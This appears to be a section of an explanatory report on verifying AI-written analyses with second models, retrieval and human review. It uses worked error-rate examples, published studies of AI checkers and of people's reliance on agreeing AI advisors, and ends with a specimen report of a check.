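Suppose eight of the 40 claims are wrong, and the first step catches 70% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 12.5% of the right ones. These two rates come from the correlated pair of models in the earlier example with 300 questions. All the rates in this case are illustrative, and fractional numbers of claims are averages over many such analyses.

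| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.6 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Not flagged | 2.4 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

If a person investigates every flag and corrects the real errors, 2.4 errors remain among the 30.4 unflagged claims. The checker then runs a second check on those claims. The table compares a second check that catches 40% of the remaining errors with one that tends to miss the same errors as the first and catches 15%. Both wrongly flag 12.5% of the correct claims.

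| Second check | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40% of what remains | 0.96 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 22% |
| Catches 15% of what remains | 0.36 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9% |

A check's value therefore depends on what share of the errors missed by earlier checks it catches, which can be very different from its overall recall. Suppose the second check, run alone, would catch 70% of all eight errors, but this average combines 94% of the errors the first check catches with only 15% of the rest. A check with an overall recall of 40% would be more useful here if its misses were unrelated to the first check's, because it would be expected to catch 40% of the remaining errors.

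Precision also falls with each check because fewer errors remain. Most of the first check's flags are real errors, but even the better second check raises more than three false alarms for each error it finds.

Neither combination makes the analysis safe to accept without reading it. With the better second check, each original error has an 18% chance of surviving (0.30 × 0.60). If the errors survive independently, there is about a 20% chance (0.82⁸) that none of the eight survives. With the worse second check, that chance is about 9%.

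### How much a second check adds

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100. All the systems together caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that GPT-5.5 had missed.

Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, found the most errors that the best model missed, although it found only 57 errors overall and five other configurations found more. It cost about $50 per paper. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Farrag's repeated reviews of design documents did find a few more, so a rerun can help, but a different reviewer seems like a better use of money.

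The 93 doesn't reflect how many comments a reader of the pooled output would have to sort through. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. A language model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and he checked only some of its decisions.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One was the deletion of a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A twelfth reviewer would probably not have helped, but a checklist of what such a paper must contain might have, because the reader then looks for each item instead of waiting for something to seem wrong.

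In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured a second check on errors that resampling can't find. They drew eight answers from Qwen3 8B to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed immediately on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%).

To test a unanimous answer, the model writes search queries for evidence against it. A program retrieves documents from a medical library, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in the prompt, for a total of nine calls and one round of retrieval. Wrong answers flipped 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. On MedQA's 100 wrong and 646 right votes, rates in those ranges would mean that 28% to 55% of the flipped answers had been wrong.

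The system combined these flips with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. It then answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%, and left the other 45% for a person. The models had only about 8 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for current systems.

### Where outside evidence takes over

Suppose the five main claims in the 40-claim analysis all pass the first check. About 7.9% of unflagged claims are wrong (2.4 ÷ 30.4). If that rate applies to the five, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.921⁵, or about 34%. The checker should open the sources for those claims even if every model agrees with them.

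Giving a model documents can help more than switching to another model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) asked language models to judge whether answers were correct, first from memory and then with three retrieved passages. The table shows how accurately they judged an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Judge | From memory | With retrieved passages |
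|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen 8B | 44% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 8B | 68% | 88% |

The Llama judge was 24 points more accurate than the Qwen judge of the same size when both relied on memory, but the two were equally accurate when they had passages to read. Retrieval improved accuracy in all of the study's 32 comparisons, though by as little as three points on a larger Llama model's answers to general trivia questions.

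Searching the open web is less dependable. *CaseFacts* (2026) tested a model on claims about US Supreme Court decisions, with and without OpenAI's web search tool. With search, the model's verdicts were about as accurate as without it, but the cases it cited as evidence were worse choices. An analyst checking a legal claim can avoid part of this problem by giving the model the ruling itself.

A system can also find the right document and still reach the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) used collections of evidence so small that almost any search would find the relevant passage. The remaining errors came later, when the system judged the evidence or validated its verdict. For the main claims, a person should read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the inference.

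For a calculation, the checker should run the numbers in a spreadsheet or a program instead of asking another model whether they look right. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reviews research on code and concludes that systems that run their code and use the result consistently outperform those that don't. But running a calculation tests only what someone entered, so a wrong formula will still give a wrong answer. Tests that models write for code can also be wrong, which is why Meta filters them before accepting them.

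Asking a model without giving it sources can still be useful. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) argues that this is faster, doesn't depend on what a search returns and can complement retrieval. In one test on published research, a GPT-5 system without a search tool noticed that a paper had given the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million, and a person then confirmed the error.

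An expert's time is best spent on questions that neither a document nor a calculation can settle, such as whether the analysis leaves out something a specialist would expect, whether its method suits the problem, and what standard of evidence the decision requires. The expert should see the main claims and unresolved objections first, because going through a list of 51 comments would use up the time on minor points.

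### Checks in use

A check can look successful on any of four measures: how often models disagreed, how much users liked the result, how many planted errors it caught and how many real errors it found. Even the number of real errors found doesn't show how much the check reduced error until someone corrects them and counts any right conclusions that the check made wrong.

The most direct evidence on real errors comes from checking published research. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers. The first pass listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and the second was meant to remove false alarms. They examined all 316 remaining flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%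 of the errors on average.

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. If its precision of 83.2% and recall of 60% held for all the papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is rough because all 60 papers in the precision test contained at least one mistake that the checker had marked as potentially serious, and the recall figure comes from planted errors.

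Most of the mistakes were minor, and the checker was less reliable at picking out the important ones. Among the confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as potentially serious and the researchers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. Someone who followed up only the mistakes the checker marked as potentially serious would have missed 24 of the 86 that the researchers marked.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers found the AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Respondents couldn't mark a review down for an error that nobody noticed, but the organisers also tested the system on planted errors, where it caught significantly more than the underlying model did by itself.

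How good a commercial reviewing tool looks can depend on the measure. Reviewer3 caught 30 of Litvak's 100 errors, the fewest of any system, and only 10.0% of the reasoning errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test. It made just 125 comments on Litvak's ten papers, compared with 512 from GPT-5.5. An editor who wants a short list of priorities may prefer that, but someone trying to find every bad inference would not.

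A company can count disagreements more easily than errors because it doesn't need an answer key. In the 40-claim case, the two models disagree on 9.6 claims, or 24%. A vendor could report this as "24% of claims flagged for attention", but the figure would be the same even if all the flagged claims were right.

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. It sends each question to three models, from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and a fourth model combines their answers. In *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Engelland says the product treats agreement as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a reason to slow down. He gives no figure for how many errors it prevents. He warns that models share blind spots, yet concludes that when AI advisors agree, "that's your green light". In the 40-claim case, following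 that advice would mean accepting 2.4 wrong claims.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks how an intelligence agency could verify that AI summaries are objective and traceable to their sources. Neither it nor the article in *Studies in Intelligence* measures how well any solution works.

### What readers do with agreement

A reader who trusts a wrong answer more after a check is worse off than before. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, even though they had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model.

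*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) examines how people use advice from several AI systems. Its 348 participants each made 50 predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and answered again. The advisors were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

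In two of the three tasks, people gave better final answers with three advisors than with one. In the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisors were not significantly better than one in any task. The next table shows how the 28 people with five advisors responded in the income task, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Advisors' split | Switched from a wrong answer to a right majority | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority | Confidence before and after |
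|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 20% | 4.16 → 4.59 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 51% | 3.65 → 3.87 |
| 3 to 2 | 31% | 68% | 3.79 → 3.17 |

People rarely resisted a unanimous panel, even when they had been right. The improvement with a single dissenter, from 20% to 51%, was not statistically significant in this task, but in the other two tasks one dissenter significantly reduced switching to the majority's answer. Advice with a 4–1 split still improved accuracy in every task, while advice with a 3–2 split did not. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but it may also be partly sensible, since a narrow majority gives people less reason to change their minds.

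Following the unanimous panels was reasonable in that experiment because they were usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed that justification by asking 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that assessed each car's photographs and specifications separately. The overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

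| What people did | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreement: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreement: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreement: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement as confirmation and ignored disagreement. Showing agreement still raised their accuracy by 3.8 points, because they followed the advice more often and it was right three times out of four. If people responded the same way to less accurate advice, showing agreement would reduce their accuracy whenever the advice was right less than about 58% of the time (12.5 ÷ 21.7). Both assessments came from the same model, so the participants were much like a checker who asks one model twice.

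Disagreement may have had no effect because the participants did not learn what it meant. A specific contradiction seems easier to use. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This suggests showing the reader the two conflicting statements rather than only a vote count.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people were more likely to accept a chatbot's correct answer when another AI source confirmed it. But that result covers only correct answers, and the car-price experiment shows the corresponding risk when the answer is wrong.

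One-sided advice can raise confidence without improving judgement. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, people's average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58.2 to 67.9, and accuracy improved. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, those who stayed wrong became 20.0% more confident after a consultancy, compared with 9.9% after a debate.

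A decision-maker can guard against some of this by writing down an answer and a confidence level before seeing the models' conclusions. The checker can then present the disagreements and the reasons for them, and give the measured error rate for claims the models agree on instead of ticking each one.

### Reporting a check

The report on a check should name every model that took part, because whether a model counts as a dissenter depends on the other models in the panel. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) compared models' answers to 15 scenarios with no single correct answer. GPT-4o was the most frequent outlier in 13 of the scenarios when the panel had three models, but in only two when it had 16.

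It should also separate the flags from the confirmed errors, and say which claims someone checked against a source. Here is a specimen for an invented analysis of the town library's falling visits:

> The analysis, which [model and version] wrote on 2 September 2026, concludes that closing the bus route caused most of the fall in visits. That conclusion depends on five of its 40 claims. [Second model and version], from another company, answered a question about each claim in a new conversation, with the council's records but without the analysis. It disagreed on ten claims, and the council's research officer opened the sources for all ten and corrected six. Two models, [names and versions], then reviewed the whole text and made 38 comments, from which the officer confirmed and corrected one further error, in a minor claim. The officer also opened the sources for the five main claims, recalculated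 their figures and found all five accurate. When the officer changed the dates so that the fall began before the closure, the first model withdrew its conclusion in nine of ten runs, compared with none of ten reruns with the original dates. On 200 earlier claims with known answers, the first two models agreed on 152, and 12 of those answers (7.9%) were wrong, so one or two errors probably remain among the 24 claims whose sources nobody opened. Nobody tested whether the library's door counter is accurate, whether the analysis leaves out another cause, or whether the other 35 claims hold when the wording changes. No transport specialist has read the analysis.
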